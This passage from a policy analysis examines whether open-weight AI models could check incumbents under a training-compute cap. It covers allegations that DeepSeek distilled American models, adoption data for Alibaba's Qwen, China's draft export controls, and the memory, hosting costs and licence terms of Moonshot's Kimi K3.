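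The advisory is less convincing about V3 and R1. It lists twelve American models from which DeepSeek allegedly took material to train V3 and R1. At least eight of these, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, came out after R1's release in January 2025. DeepSeek might have used material from them for later updates, but not for the original models. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are the clearest candidates for use in training the originals.

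DeepSeek says V3's base model was trained on ordinary web pages and e-books. Guo and colleagues concede that some pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from those models indirectly. They deny intentionally adding such material in the last phase of pre-training, and say that the reasoning examples for fine-tuning R1 came from an earlier version of R1. Outsiders can't settle the matter because they can't check DeepSeek's training data or the American companies' access logs. Toner's (2026) testimony to the US Senate cited documents on the campaigns from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all of which compete with the companies they accuse.

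V3 needed few operations per token because of its architecture, so distillation would not explain that efficiency even if the accusations are right. Copied answers could have increased how much the model gained from its training, especially in reasoning, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

### Replies from China and from sceptics

China's commerce ministry called the advisory groundless. It argued that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies use too, and that Washington wants to suppress competition and monopolise computing power (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Xiao Qian, a governance scholar at Tsinghua University, warned in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* that higher barriers to entry in the name of security could hold back AI development worldwide.

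Some American companies partly agree. The July 2026 open letter on open weights asked policymakers not to confuse distillation with unlawful misappropriation, according to CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*. OpenAI signed the letter five months after its complaint about DeepSeek. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, said in July that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's.

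Western developers also use other companies' models as teachers. CNAS (2026) notes that the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, used distillation to develop its open model Olmo 3. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* describes Western developers training on data from Chinese open models and gives Thinking Machines' Inkling as an example. A developer doesn't need false accounts to use an open model as a teacher, because it can download the weights and generate as much text as its chips allow.

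CNAS, a Washington think tank, defines "adversarial" distillation as large-scale, unauthorised extraction for a foreign adversary or entities under its jurisdiction. In July, the White House similarly distinguished covert industrial campaigns from small or authorised uses. This distinction makes sense for theft and espionage but is irrelevant to a compute cap, because the student model gains the same ability whether or not the teacher model's owner agreed.

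### The countermeasures

The first defences were technical. Anthropic built software to detect suspicious patterns, such as hundreds of coordinated accounts sending the same narrow request, and tightened its checks on new customers. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about suspected campaigns, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The security agencies later recommended subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make the copied data less useful.

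None of these measures is fully reliable. Anthropic found one network of resellers that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. Toner described companies' efforts to detect misuse of all kinds as a mixed success, because stricter controls also make their products harder to use.

In October, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. Gonzalez (2026), in *Washington bans DeepSeek from government agencies*, discusses the ban in the context of long-running complaints about distillation. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, reports that the order also covers third-party services built with DeepSeek, which are difficult to track, but does not cover private use. The US government also imposed sanctions on Chinese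 companies over alleged theft of trade secrets. China's commerce ministry objected to both measures and credited the companies' progress to long-term research and investment, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

The October order takes some customers away from DeepSeek but does not stop anyone from querying an American model or downloading a Chinese one. The technical defences matter more for entrenchment. If they work, they remove a cheap way to catch up, and honest newcomers may also find it harder to get access.

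### Could an open developer keep up without a teacher?

R1-Zero is the best evidence that DeepSeek could train a reasoning model without examples from a stronger one. It learned to reason from problems with checkable answers, although its base model's training data probably included some of OpenAI's outputs from the web. The method works less well for tasks such as writing, where no simple program can check whether an answer is good. If another model supplies the reward, the model being trained may learn to exploit that model's mistakes. Examples from a stronger model are most valuable for these tasks.

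ByteDance, TikTok's owner, is a rough comparison. According to *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026), its founder barred researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result. Dario Amodei, in a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, likewise treats distillation mainly as a way to save time and chips. He argues that it can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it. On this evidence, an open developer would probably still reach a given level of capability without distillation, but later.

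A cap could shorten the delay by ruling out larger training runs. But incumbents could still make advances like o1 and keep the methods secret, whereas DeepSeek published its own methods.

### Counting a teacher's compute

Suppose a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP takes effect, and an incumbent may keep a model it has already trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. If the law counts only the compute used in a new model's own training, the incumbent can use its oversized model to teach new models that each stay within the limit. Competitors may use that model to teach their own only if the incumbent lets them. The cap would then protect the owners of old models even more than it first appears.

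Aguirre's rule, under which a distilled model inherits its teacher's compute, closes this loophole. Every student of the oversized model would exceed the cap, including the incumbent's own. But the rule is hard to apply:

- **Accidental teaching.** V3's base model learned from web pages that contained OpenAI's answers. A strict rule would make almost any model trained on the recent web a student of GPT-4 or its successors.
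- **Shared ancestors.** V3 learned from an R1-series model that DeepSeek had built on V3's own base. Simple addition would count the same 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP twice.
- **Proof.** The best evidence of distillation from a closed model is in its owner's logs, so a regulator would depend on incumbents to report their competitors. An open teacher leaves no such logs.

Counting only the compute used to generate the teacher's data would be simpler, but it would miss nearly all of the benefit. A teacher with 100 billion active parameters uses about two FLOP per parameter for each token, so generating 4.3 billion tokens takes less than 10²¹ FLOP. A better rule might apply full inheritance to deliberate distillation above some volume, ignore incidental web text and count a shared ancestor only once. Developers would have to keep records of their training data for inspection.

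A regulator that cared mostly about competition could do the reverse by counting only the student's training and requiring the owners of oversized models to let others distil them. Open models would then catch up much faster, but the abilities that the cap is meant to contain would also spread. Anthropic warns that models distilled without permission are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. DeepSeek's own assessment offers some evidence for the wider concern about open models. DeepSeek rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, and R1 got a higher rating only with a separate risk-control system, which people who run the weights themselves don't have to use.

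How closely an open model matches the best closed models depends less on the amount of training compute than on how well its developer used it. V3 outscored Llama 3.1 405B with a twelfth of the training compute, so a company could release a model trained at exactly the cap with outdated methods and still leave everyone else far behind. A rule requiring open releases would have to compare them with the best closed models on current tests, including tests of ordinary work. By that standard, DeepSeek came close to GPT-4o and o1 within months, but mostly after their developers had moved on to newer models.

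## Qwen and who builds on open models

An open release weakens incumbents only if people outside the developer use the model. Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba, provides the most evidence of such use because people download and adapt it more than any other open-weight family. Qwen is also relevant to the fourth condition, continuity, because Alibaba has kept its newest flagship closed and the Chinese government drafted rules in 2026 on which AI technologies may leave the country.

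### Downloads and derivative models

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted 942 million downloads of Qwen models from Hugging Face by March 2026, about twice as many as for Llama. The count covers some 1,500 open language models released since ChatGPT. Qwen overtook Llama only in September 2025. In February 2026, the month Alibaba released Qwen3.5, Qwen models had more than twice as many downloads as those of the next eight major developers combined.

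These figures are a poor guide to the number of users. A download is any request for a model's files, including requests from programs. A software test that fetches the same small model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a company that downloads a model once and runs it for millions of customers may add only one. Lambert and Brand filtered abnormal spikes from the data up to July 2025, but not from later data.

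Derivative models, which outsiders make by fine-tuning or otherwise adapting a release, are better evidence that people build on it. Lambert and Brand counted a model as a derivative if it had more than five downloads and its uploader had tagged one of the 1,500 models as its base. They left out copies that only repackage a model for use on a personal computer. By this count, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026. Llama's share peaked at 44 per cent in August 2024 and fell to 11 per cent. These figures don't include adaptations that companies keep private.

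One of the most popular Qwen derivatives came from a competitor, DeepSeek, which trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on outputs from its R1 model. The derivative had 24.7 million downloads by May 2026.

Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of downloads in the study, and Qwen leads that group with 44 per cent. Among models with more than 250 billion parameters, DeepSeek leads with 47 per cent. Even a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would leave plenty of room to train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Qwen's popularity is therefore strong evidence that people want free models they can adapt, but weaker evidence that they would use one at the cap.

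### Use in research

Scientific papers show more clearly who uses which model. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million full-text articles for the names of language models. Software trained on labelled examples then filtered out passing mentions and disclosures that AI had helped with the writing. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 that used a language model as a research tool or studied one.

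Papers that use only one model family are probably a better guide to researchers' preferences, since a paper that compares many models will include the popular ones anyway. In the first half of 2026, 44 per cent of single-family papers used an open-weight family. Qwen accounted for 22 per cent, against 8.6 per cent for Llama and 3 per cent for DeepSeek. The share using OpenAI's closed GPT models fell from 80.9 per cent in 2023 to 44.2 per cent.

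Much of Qwen's following is in China. After statistical adjustment, 37.1 per cent of 2026 papers listing a Chinese institution used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2 per cent of papers with no visible link to China. In the second group, 18.5 per cent used other open-weight models. More than a quarter of this group therefore used open-weight models, but mostly from Western or older academic families.

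### Companies and governments

Airbnb told congressional investigators that it runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant for guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). In an April 2026 letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) quoted its chief executive, Brian Chesky, as saying that the company relied on Qwen over American alternatives because Qwen was "fast and cheap".

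The delivery company DoorDash has gone further, approving and deploying 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) names Anysphere, maker of the coding tool Cursor, as a third user of Chinese open-weight models.

Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. The companies took a model that somebody else had trained, adapted it, and ran it without the developer's involvement, which is close to what supporters of open weights hope for. But both are large businesses with plenty of engineers, so they are an easy test of the third condition, the means to run a model.

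Governments build on open weights too. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of state-backed AI projects outside the United States and China that includes 50 language-model projects. Of the 40 that disclose how they build their models, 23 start from an existing open-weight model, although four of those also train one from scratch. A state that cannot afford to train a competitive model can at least adapt an open one to its own languages and needs.

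### Why the usage figures disagree

How much open weights seem to have changed the market depends heavily on how market share is measured. The measures differ most between OpenRouter, a service through which developers can reach many open and closed models, and the production systems of American enterprises. Both measures cover API use, in which a customer's software sends requests to a model that someone else runs.

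| Measure | Result | Whose choices it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face downloads, to March 2026 | Qwen 942 million, Llama 476 million | Developers, researchers, hobbyists and automated software |
| New derivative models, February 2026 | Qwen 69% | People who publish adapted models |
| Single-family research papers, first half of 2026 | Qwen 22%, closed GPT models 44% | Researchers |
| Activity on OpenRouter, July 2026 | Chinese open-weight models about 66% | Developers who can switch models easily |
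| Production API use by US enterprises | Three providers roughly 88% | Companies with established suppliers |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between customers. In *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, the investor Tunguz put open-weight models at 69.1 per cent of the OpenRouter traffic he could classify as open or closed. He also described the platform as a place where developers compare prices daily and can send each request to whichever model suits it best. A bank or insurer that has tested one supplier's model, negotiated a contract and trained its staff is unlikely to switch so readily. OpenRouter is also small, handling just under 1 per cent of the market for running language models in 2025, according to *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025).

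Open models also have a smaller share of revenue than of tokens, because they cost less to use. In Nagle and Yue's 2025 data, closed models cost about six times as much per token as open ones, handled 80 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter and took more than 95 per cent of the revenue. If the same price ratio applied to the traffic that Tunguz measured, closed models would take about 73 per cent of the revenue (30.9 × 6 ÷ (30.9 × 6 + 69.1)) from 30.9 per cent of the tokens. Incumbents could therefore lose most of the traffic to open models and keep most of the income that pays for research and chips.

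Neither API measure includes usage by companies that run models on their own servers. Airbnb's hundreds of thousands of daily requests to Qwen produce no sales for Alibaba and don't have to go through OpenRouter. Figures for API use and spending therefore understate the use of open models, possibly by a lot.

Even on OpenRouter, Qwen is less prominent than its downloads suggest. Among the ten most-used open models in January 2026, DeepSeek had 31.1 per cent of the tokens and Xiaomi 27.2 per cent. This fits the pattern in the downloads, since people can run Qwen's small models themselves but tend to rent access to DeepSeek's large ones.

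Whether the market looks competitive can even depend on the choice of measure. Competition authorities often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share, and American agencies consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found the use of frontier models spread across a dozen providers and calculated a score of about 1,150. But on the enterprise figure, three firms hold 88 per cent between them, which would give a score of at least 2,580 even if their shares were equal. The enterprise figure is probably more relevant to entrenchment, because much of the incumbents' money comes from enterprises.

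### Why buyers pay for closed models

Nagle and Yue looked for cases in which OpenRouter customers used a closed model although an open one was cheaper and better on standard tests. They calculated that average prices would have fallen by more than 70 per cent if those customers had switched. Across the whole market, they put the saving at about $24.8 billion for 2025, with a range of $20 billion to $48 billion depending on how they estimated the market's size.

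Some of these customers may have had good reasons. Tests can miss things that matter in daily use, such as a model's style or how often it invents facts. A company that has spent months adjusting its instructions to one model would have to redo some of that work if it switched. An established supplier also gives the customer somebody to hold responsible if something goes wrong.

Other reasons are closer to mistakes or habit. Customers may not notice that a better model has come out, or may choose a famous brand because nobody will blame them for it. Nagle and Yue also met organisations that believed an open model would expose their data to competitors, or that foreign agents could intercept requests to a Chinese model running on the customer's own machines.

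The study cannot establish how much each reason matters, and it classifies a closed model as inferior using only price and test scores. If the tests missed a real difference in quality, the $24.8 billion estimate is too high. It also leaves out the value of open models as a basis for fine-tuning, which may be considerable.

Since then OpenRouter's customers have moved towards open models in large numbers, which suggests that price does matter to people who can switch easily. Enterprise customers have moved much less. This is a problem for the fifth condition, which requires the incumbents' advantage to lie mainly in the model. Some of what Nagle and Yue describe would persist even if a cap made every model equally good, because a company's reluctance to change suppliers does not depend on training compute.

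Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, predicts a similar division of the market. The leading closed developers would form an oligopoly like today's cloud market, while open models would create more total value but spread the revenue over many companies.

### Alibaba's closed flagship

Alibaba supplies the most popular open models, but it kept its best model, Qwen4-Max, for paying customers. It launched the model in mid-November 2026 without releasing the weights, and said Qwen4-Max rivalled models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Other developers have attached tighter terms to the weights they release, as Meta did with Muse Spark Open.

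Alibaba's choice is part of a wider change. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* cites the newsletter ChinaTalk, which observed in April 2026 that some Chinese developers had begun to keep their latest weights private and concluded that they could not afford to train expensive models and then give them away. The article predicts that a mixture of open and closed models will continue.

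*Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) uses Hugging Face data to estimate what owners of large models gain and lose by being open. It finds that the immediate benefits cover less than half of the immediate costs, which implies that owners release weights mainly for later gains. A company with that motive has less reason to keep releasing its best models once it has won the users it wanted. It might keep releasing small models to attract developers while charging for its flagship, which is roughly what Alibaba does now.

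Under a cap, that arrangement would not satisfy the first two conditions. Small Qwen models would help startups build applications, but only releasing the flagship would give everyone a model comparable to the incumbents'.

### China's rules on releases

The Chinese government could also end the supply. In July 2026 the commerce ministry met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, with options up to a ban on public release, according to CNAS (2026). Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expected a three-tier system in which developers could freely release basic models, would need a security review for frontier models, and would have to keep the most sensitive ones in China.

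Draft export controls followed on 16 October. They cover 23 AI technologies, including language models, but exempt access through APIs, websites and apps, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported. A foreign customer could therefore use a restricted model online, but moving the model itself to a server abroad would require permission. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) says Beijing wants more oversight of this kind of transfer.

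*中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, an explanation by 玉渊谭天, a social-media account linked to state television, lists some of the draft's numerical criteria. They include training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP, more than two trillion parameters, and capability among the world's top ten. DeepSeek V3 used about a thirtieth of that compute. Even DeepSeek V4-Pro, with 49 billion active parameters, would need about 340 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The capability criterion matters more for the open-weight remedy, because a model good enough to rival the incumbents' would probably be in the top ten however little compute its developer had used.

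For now, the draft is lenient toward open releases. Developers who publish weights would automatically get a licence when they file the paperwork, and the controls would not apply to technology that is already public. But developers could not export a model of any size if it was trained on what the state classes as "core data".

Exporters had to register certain transfers from the day the draft appeared, and public consultation ran until 15 November. By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state-linked account promised companies could operate as usual.

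CNAS, in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, interpreted the draft as a possible shift away from China's long support for open-weight models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, pointed out in August that people had predicted a crackdown since R1, but releases had continued. China also has reasons to keep allowing them. Cheung and Wang describe open weights as a deliberate response to the country's shortage of computing power, and a ban would give up much of the foreign following that Chinese developers have built. Still, once a licensing system exists, officials can make the automatic licence conditional without drafting a new law. A foreign business that relies on the next Qwen now depends on those officials' decisions as well as Alibaba's.

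### Does one dependence replace another?

On 20 November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The report found that these models were already widely used across the economy and that much of this use was hard to track. It attributed their popularity to cost, customisation and near-frontier performance, and conceded that the United States had no open-weight alternative that could compete on both price and performance. It also described open release as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and argued that the stage of profiting from that dependence had begun.

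The chairs compare the models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers kept buying that equipment after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to pay to have it removed. According to Smalley, the chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

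The comparison is only partly convincing. Alibaba can't switch off or reprice a copy of Qwen on Airbnb's servers, and the committees accept that running models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, far less than the years it took to remove Huawei equipment. The worry about behaviour is harder to dismiss. The report warns that Chinese models may differ from others in ways that ordinary tests miss, and having the weights doesn't necessarily let a company find such a flaw.

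Countries with fewer resources are at greater risk of becoming dependent on China. Lawfare argues that free weights are useless without chips, data centres and other expensive components, and that China can use the free weights to sell the rest, much as it once used subsidised telecoms equipment. Airbnb avoids this because it can rent American servers. A government that takes Chinese weights together with Chinese chips and cloud services would find it much harder to switch suppliers. CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* similarly argues that uncritical use of Chinese open models in Europe would replace dependence on American companies with dependence on Chinese ones.

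Users of an open-weight model depend on the model's developer mainly for the next version. Without a cap, a developer's failure to release one can matter within months. Llama's share of traffic among the leading open models on OpenRouter fell from 37.4 per cent in January 2025 to zero that August, as customers moved to newer Chinese models. Under a cap, an old release would stay useful for longer, but it would still fall behind as other developers improved their methods.

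Llama's fall is also encouraging, because it shows how fast users can switch to a better model family. OpenAI's gpt-oss also gained downloads quickly, although OpenAI had entered the open-weight market late. Lambert and Brand found that six months after release, the larger gpt-oss model had about 20 times as many downloads as the tenth most-downloaded model of similar size had at the same age.

A capping regime that relied on open weights could therefore reduce the risk by securing suppliers in more than one country. In September 2026 that would have been difficult near the frontier, where most capable open-weight models were Chinese, as Hedlin observed in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026). The American releases that followed in the autumn helped somewhat, but they too came from companies that could stop releasing weights at any time.

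## Kimi K3 and the cost of running an open model

Open-weight models are free to download, but running them means paying for chips. A small Qwen model costs little to run. Kimi K3, which the Chinese startup Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly seven times as many as Llama 3.1 405B. It came close to the best closed models, so it meets the second of the five conditions, comparability, better than most open releases. It does much worse on the third, which is that others can afford to run and adapt the model.

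### K3 and K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July and at first sold access only through its own service. The next day Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, gave it 57 points on its Intelligence Index, which combined nine tests. K3 came third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and about level with Claude Opus 4.8. The best open-weight model until then, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, had scored 51.

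Moonshot did not have enough chips for the customers this attracted. Within days it stopped taking new subscriptions, according to Taboga's *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Chips were already short in March, when CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) reported that some business customers had offered spending commitments of tens of millions of dollars to get priority. Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July, and Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* argues that the company almost surely needed other hosts to meet demand.

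Moonshot AI followed K3 with K3.1 Pro on 23 October and released the new model's weights in early November. According to the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is K3 with much more post-training, mainly reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot also cut hacking data from the training material.

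Artificial Analysis had since changed its index, so K3's 57 points from July are not comparable with later scores. On the new version, K3 scored 44 points and K3.1 Pro scored 55, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). The score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether a model can complete programming jobs through a command line, rose from 13 to 67 per cent, but the score on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, rose only from 23 to 25 per cent.

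K3.1 Pro launched three points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and two ahead of GPT-6 Astra, based on the scores in Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). By 4 December, it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

Moonshot gained those 11 points with K3.1 Pro without pre-training a new base model, so other developers could potentially improve an open base model a lot even if it was released somewhat below a compute cap. But they would need the chips for large-scale reinforcement learning, and Moonshot made K3.1 Pro itself, so it isn't an example of an outside developer doing this.

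### How much memory K3 needs

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters. For each token, it uses 104 billion of them, which make up 16 of its 896 experts and the parts that every token uses, according to Moonshot AI's documentation, *Kimi K3*. The hardware must still hold all 2.8 trillion in memory, because the next token may need different experts.

Moonshot released the weights in a format called MXFP4, which uses four bits, or half a byte, for each parameter:

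2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

Two standard servers with eight H100s each can't hold the model, because their sixteen 80-gigabyte chips have only 1.28 terabytes of memory in total. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, lists the download at 1.56 terabytes, which is more than four bits per parameter would require. MXFP4 adds an eight-bit scaling factor for every 32 parameters, which brings the total to about 1.49 terabytes, and Moonshot presumably stores some parts of the model more precisely.

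The weights alone would therefore fill twenty 80-gigabyte chips. In practice a user would need three eight-chip servers, which leaves 360 gigabytes for the text of conversations and other working data. Users can't save much by compressing the model further, since its weights are already four-bit. The only Dell machine listed as compatible is a server with Nvidia's newer B300 chips, eight of which together have more than two terabytes of memory.

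K3 needs about twice the memory of Llama 3.1 405B at its usual 16 bits, but only a quarter of the arithmetic. A model performs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token it produces, so K3 needs 208 billion operations and Llama needs 810 billion. This makes K3 relatively cheap for a host whose many customers share one copy of the weights, but expensive for someone who runs it alone.

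Adapting K3 can take far more memory than running it. A standard way of fine-tuning every parameter needs about 16 bytes per parameter, including records the training software uses to make its adjustments. For K3 that comes to about 45 terabytes, or the memory of 560 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Methods that use less memory train only a small set of added weights, leaving the originals unchanged, but they still need the whole model in memory.

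### The cost of a private copy

DeepSeek assumed a rental price of two dollars per chip-hour when it calculated the cost of training V3. At that price, 24 chips cost $48 an hour, or about $420,000 a year. What a token costs then depends on how busy the chips are:

cost per million output tokens = hourly rent ÷ millions of tokens produced per hour

Taboga gives K3's speed on Moonshot's service as 32.9 tokens per second. At that speed, a private copy serving one user without pause would produce about 118,000 tokens an hour, at a cost of roughly $405 per million. Moonshot charged $15 per million. A private copy would match that price only if it served about 27 such users at once, day and night.

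This slightly overstates the number of users needed, because Moonshot also charges for the text that customers send in. About 18 constant users would be enough with the mix of input and output that Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* uses for its average price. But the calculation leaves out staff and spare machines, and it assumes that the rented chips are as fast as Moonshot's.

A company that uses open models as heavily as Airbnb could probably keep three servers busy, but a university department or a small firm mostly could not. Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot seeks revenue-sharing deals with US tech giants* likewise reports that analysts expect few users to run K3 on their own machines. Some might do so for privacy or control, but it would be expensive.

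A smaller open model is often the better choice for such users. Willison noted that a late-July version of DeepSeek's V4-Flash scored 50 on Artificial Analysis's index at about three cents per task. K3 scored 57 at 94 cents. V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, which would fit into about 142 gigabytes at half a byte each. For many purposes, seven more points are not worth thirty times the cost, but an open model chosen for its low price does not necessarily compete with the incumbents' best models.

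### Prices per token and per task

Most users will rent K3 from a host, so its effect on incumbents depends on hosted prices. Developers quote these per million tokens, which can mislead because some models write many more tokens than others to complete the same task. Artificial Analysis therefore also calculates an average cost per task. Taboga compares the total bill for running every test in the index:

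| Model | Weights | Price per million output tokens | Cost per task | Bill for the whole index | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Open | $15.00 | $0.94 | $2,437 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $30.00 | $1.04 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $25.00 | $1.80 | $3,753 | 58 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $50.00 | – | $5,631 | 73 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $6.00 | – | $640 | 52 |
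| GLM-5.2 | Open | $4.40 | $0.32 | $712 | 177 |

K3's output tokens cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but its average task cost only 10 per cent less and its total bill was 29 per cent lower. The savings were smaller than the gap in token prices partly because K3 generated about 130 million tokens during the tests, roughly twice the median. Artificial Analysis also found that K3 took about two and a half times as long per task as Claude Fable 5 on a test of long office projects.

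Grok 4.5, a closed model from xAI, was slightly less capable than K3 but cost about a quarter as much to evaluate. Open weights do not guarantee a low price, at least for a model this large.

K3.1 Pro reversed the relation between price per token and price per task. Its output tokens cost $10 per million, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5's. A Korean news report, *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴* (송, 2026), found it 2.8 times cheaper per task. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* puts the average cost per task at $2.11, on a harder set of tasks than in July. So by October, customers who wanted something close to the best closed model did save a good deal, although the model they got was still slow and wordy.

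### A licence that charges the hosts

Any cloud company could host most earlier open models without permission, and competition between hosts kept prices low. K3's licence, however, requires a company that sells access to language models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before using K3 commercially if its total revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $20 million in any twelve months.

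Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform exceeds it, and expects Moonshot to take a share of the hosts' revenue. Outlook Business reports that Moonshot was seeking revenue-sharing deals with large American technology companies, and that the Chinese firm Chinasoft already had one. When the weights came out, OpenRouter listed seven hosts for K3, and Willison noted that most charged exactly what Moonshot did. Hosts that owe Moonshot a share of their sales have less room to undercut it, which might explain the matching prices, though a shortage of suitable chips might also explain them.

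The licence is considerably looser for companies that build products. They can use K3 internally for free and without conditions. They can also sell applications that contain K3 on the same terms until a product passes 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, at which point it must display the name "Kimi K3". The licence for K2, Moonshot's previous generation, had only this display rule. K3.1 Pro has its own licence (Moonshot AI, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*).

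Moonshot's rule restricts medium-sized hosts as well as the largest companies, which were the only ones Meta's Llama licence restricted. Medium-sized hosts are the firms most likely to compete on price. The rule gives Moonshot income that could pay for its next model, but it weakens the check on prices that supporters expect from open weights.

It also creates a legal risk. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who thinks American courts might treat downloading a model as a transfer of information that the government can't easily prohibit. A contract with a Chinese company is a more usual target for sanctions or a transaction ban. American hosts could lose the right to sell K3 even if anyone could still download it.

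### Who earns money from a free model

Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, bases much of his analysis of technology companies on marginal cost, the cost of serving one more customer. For ordinary software, which can be copied, this is close to zero. Thompson argues that AI is different because every answer uses chips and electricity.

When a rival gives away a model as good as an AI developer's, customers still have to pay someone to run it, whereas they can have an equally good free program for nothing. The money they stop paying the developer for the model can go to whoever owns the chips, or customers can keep it.

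Taboga similarly argues that customers buy a finished AI service, which consists of a model plus the software that directs it, the tools it can use, sources of current information, the chips, and guarantees about security and reliability. Releasing the weights provides only the model. Moonshot's pause in subscriptions shows how much the other parts matter, because the company had one of the world's best models and could not sell it to everyone who wanted it.

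Chipmakers have welcomed K3. Nvidia offers a trial version on its own service (NVIDIA, *Kimi-K3*), and Huawei announced support for K3.1 Pro on two of its systems, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). R1 had raised fears that efficient models would reduce demand for chips, but cheaper tokens led people to use more of them, and Nvidia's quarterly revenue grew from $44 billion in early 2025 to $82 billion a year later.

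Some chip owners are also incumbents or close partners of incumbents, which matters for the open-weight remedy. Google trains leading closed models and rents out computing power. Amazon has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. A newcomer that builds on K3 instead of paying for an OpenAI model may well still pay one of OpenAI's investors to run it.

### How investors reacted to R1 and K3

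Share prices offer some evidence of who loses from an open release. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, compared price changes around the releases of R1 and K3. He measured each change between the closing prices on the first and last days of a short window. The window for R1 starts four days after the release because investors reacted only once outside analyses had spread.

| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
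|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 (mostly technology) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX (chip companies) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | no data | −35.1% |
| OpenAI (futures) | no data | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | no data | −1.8% |

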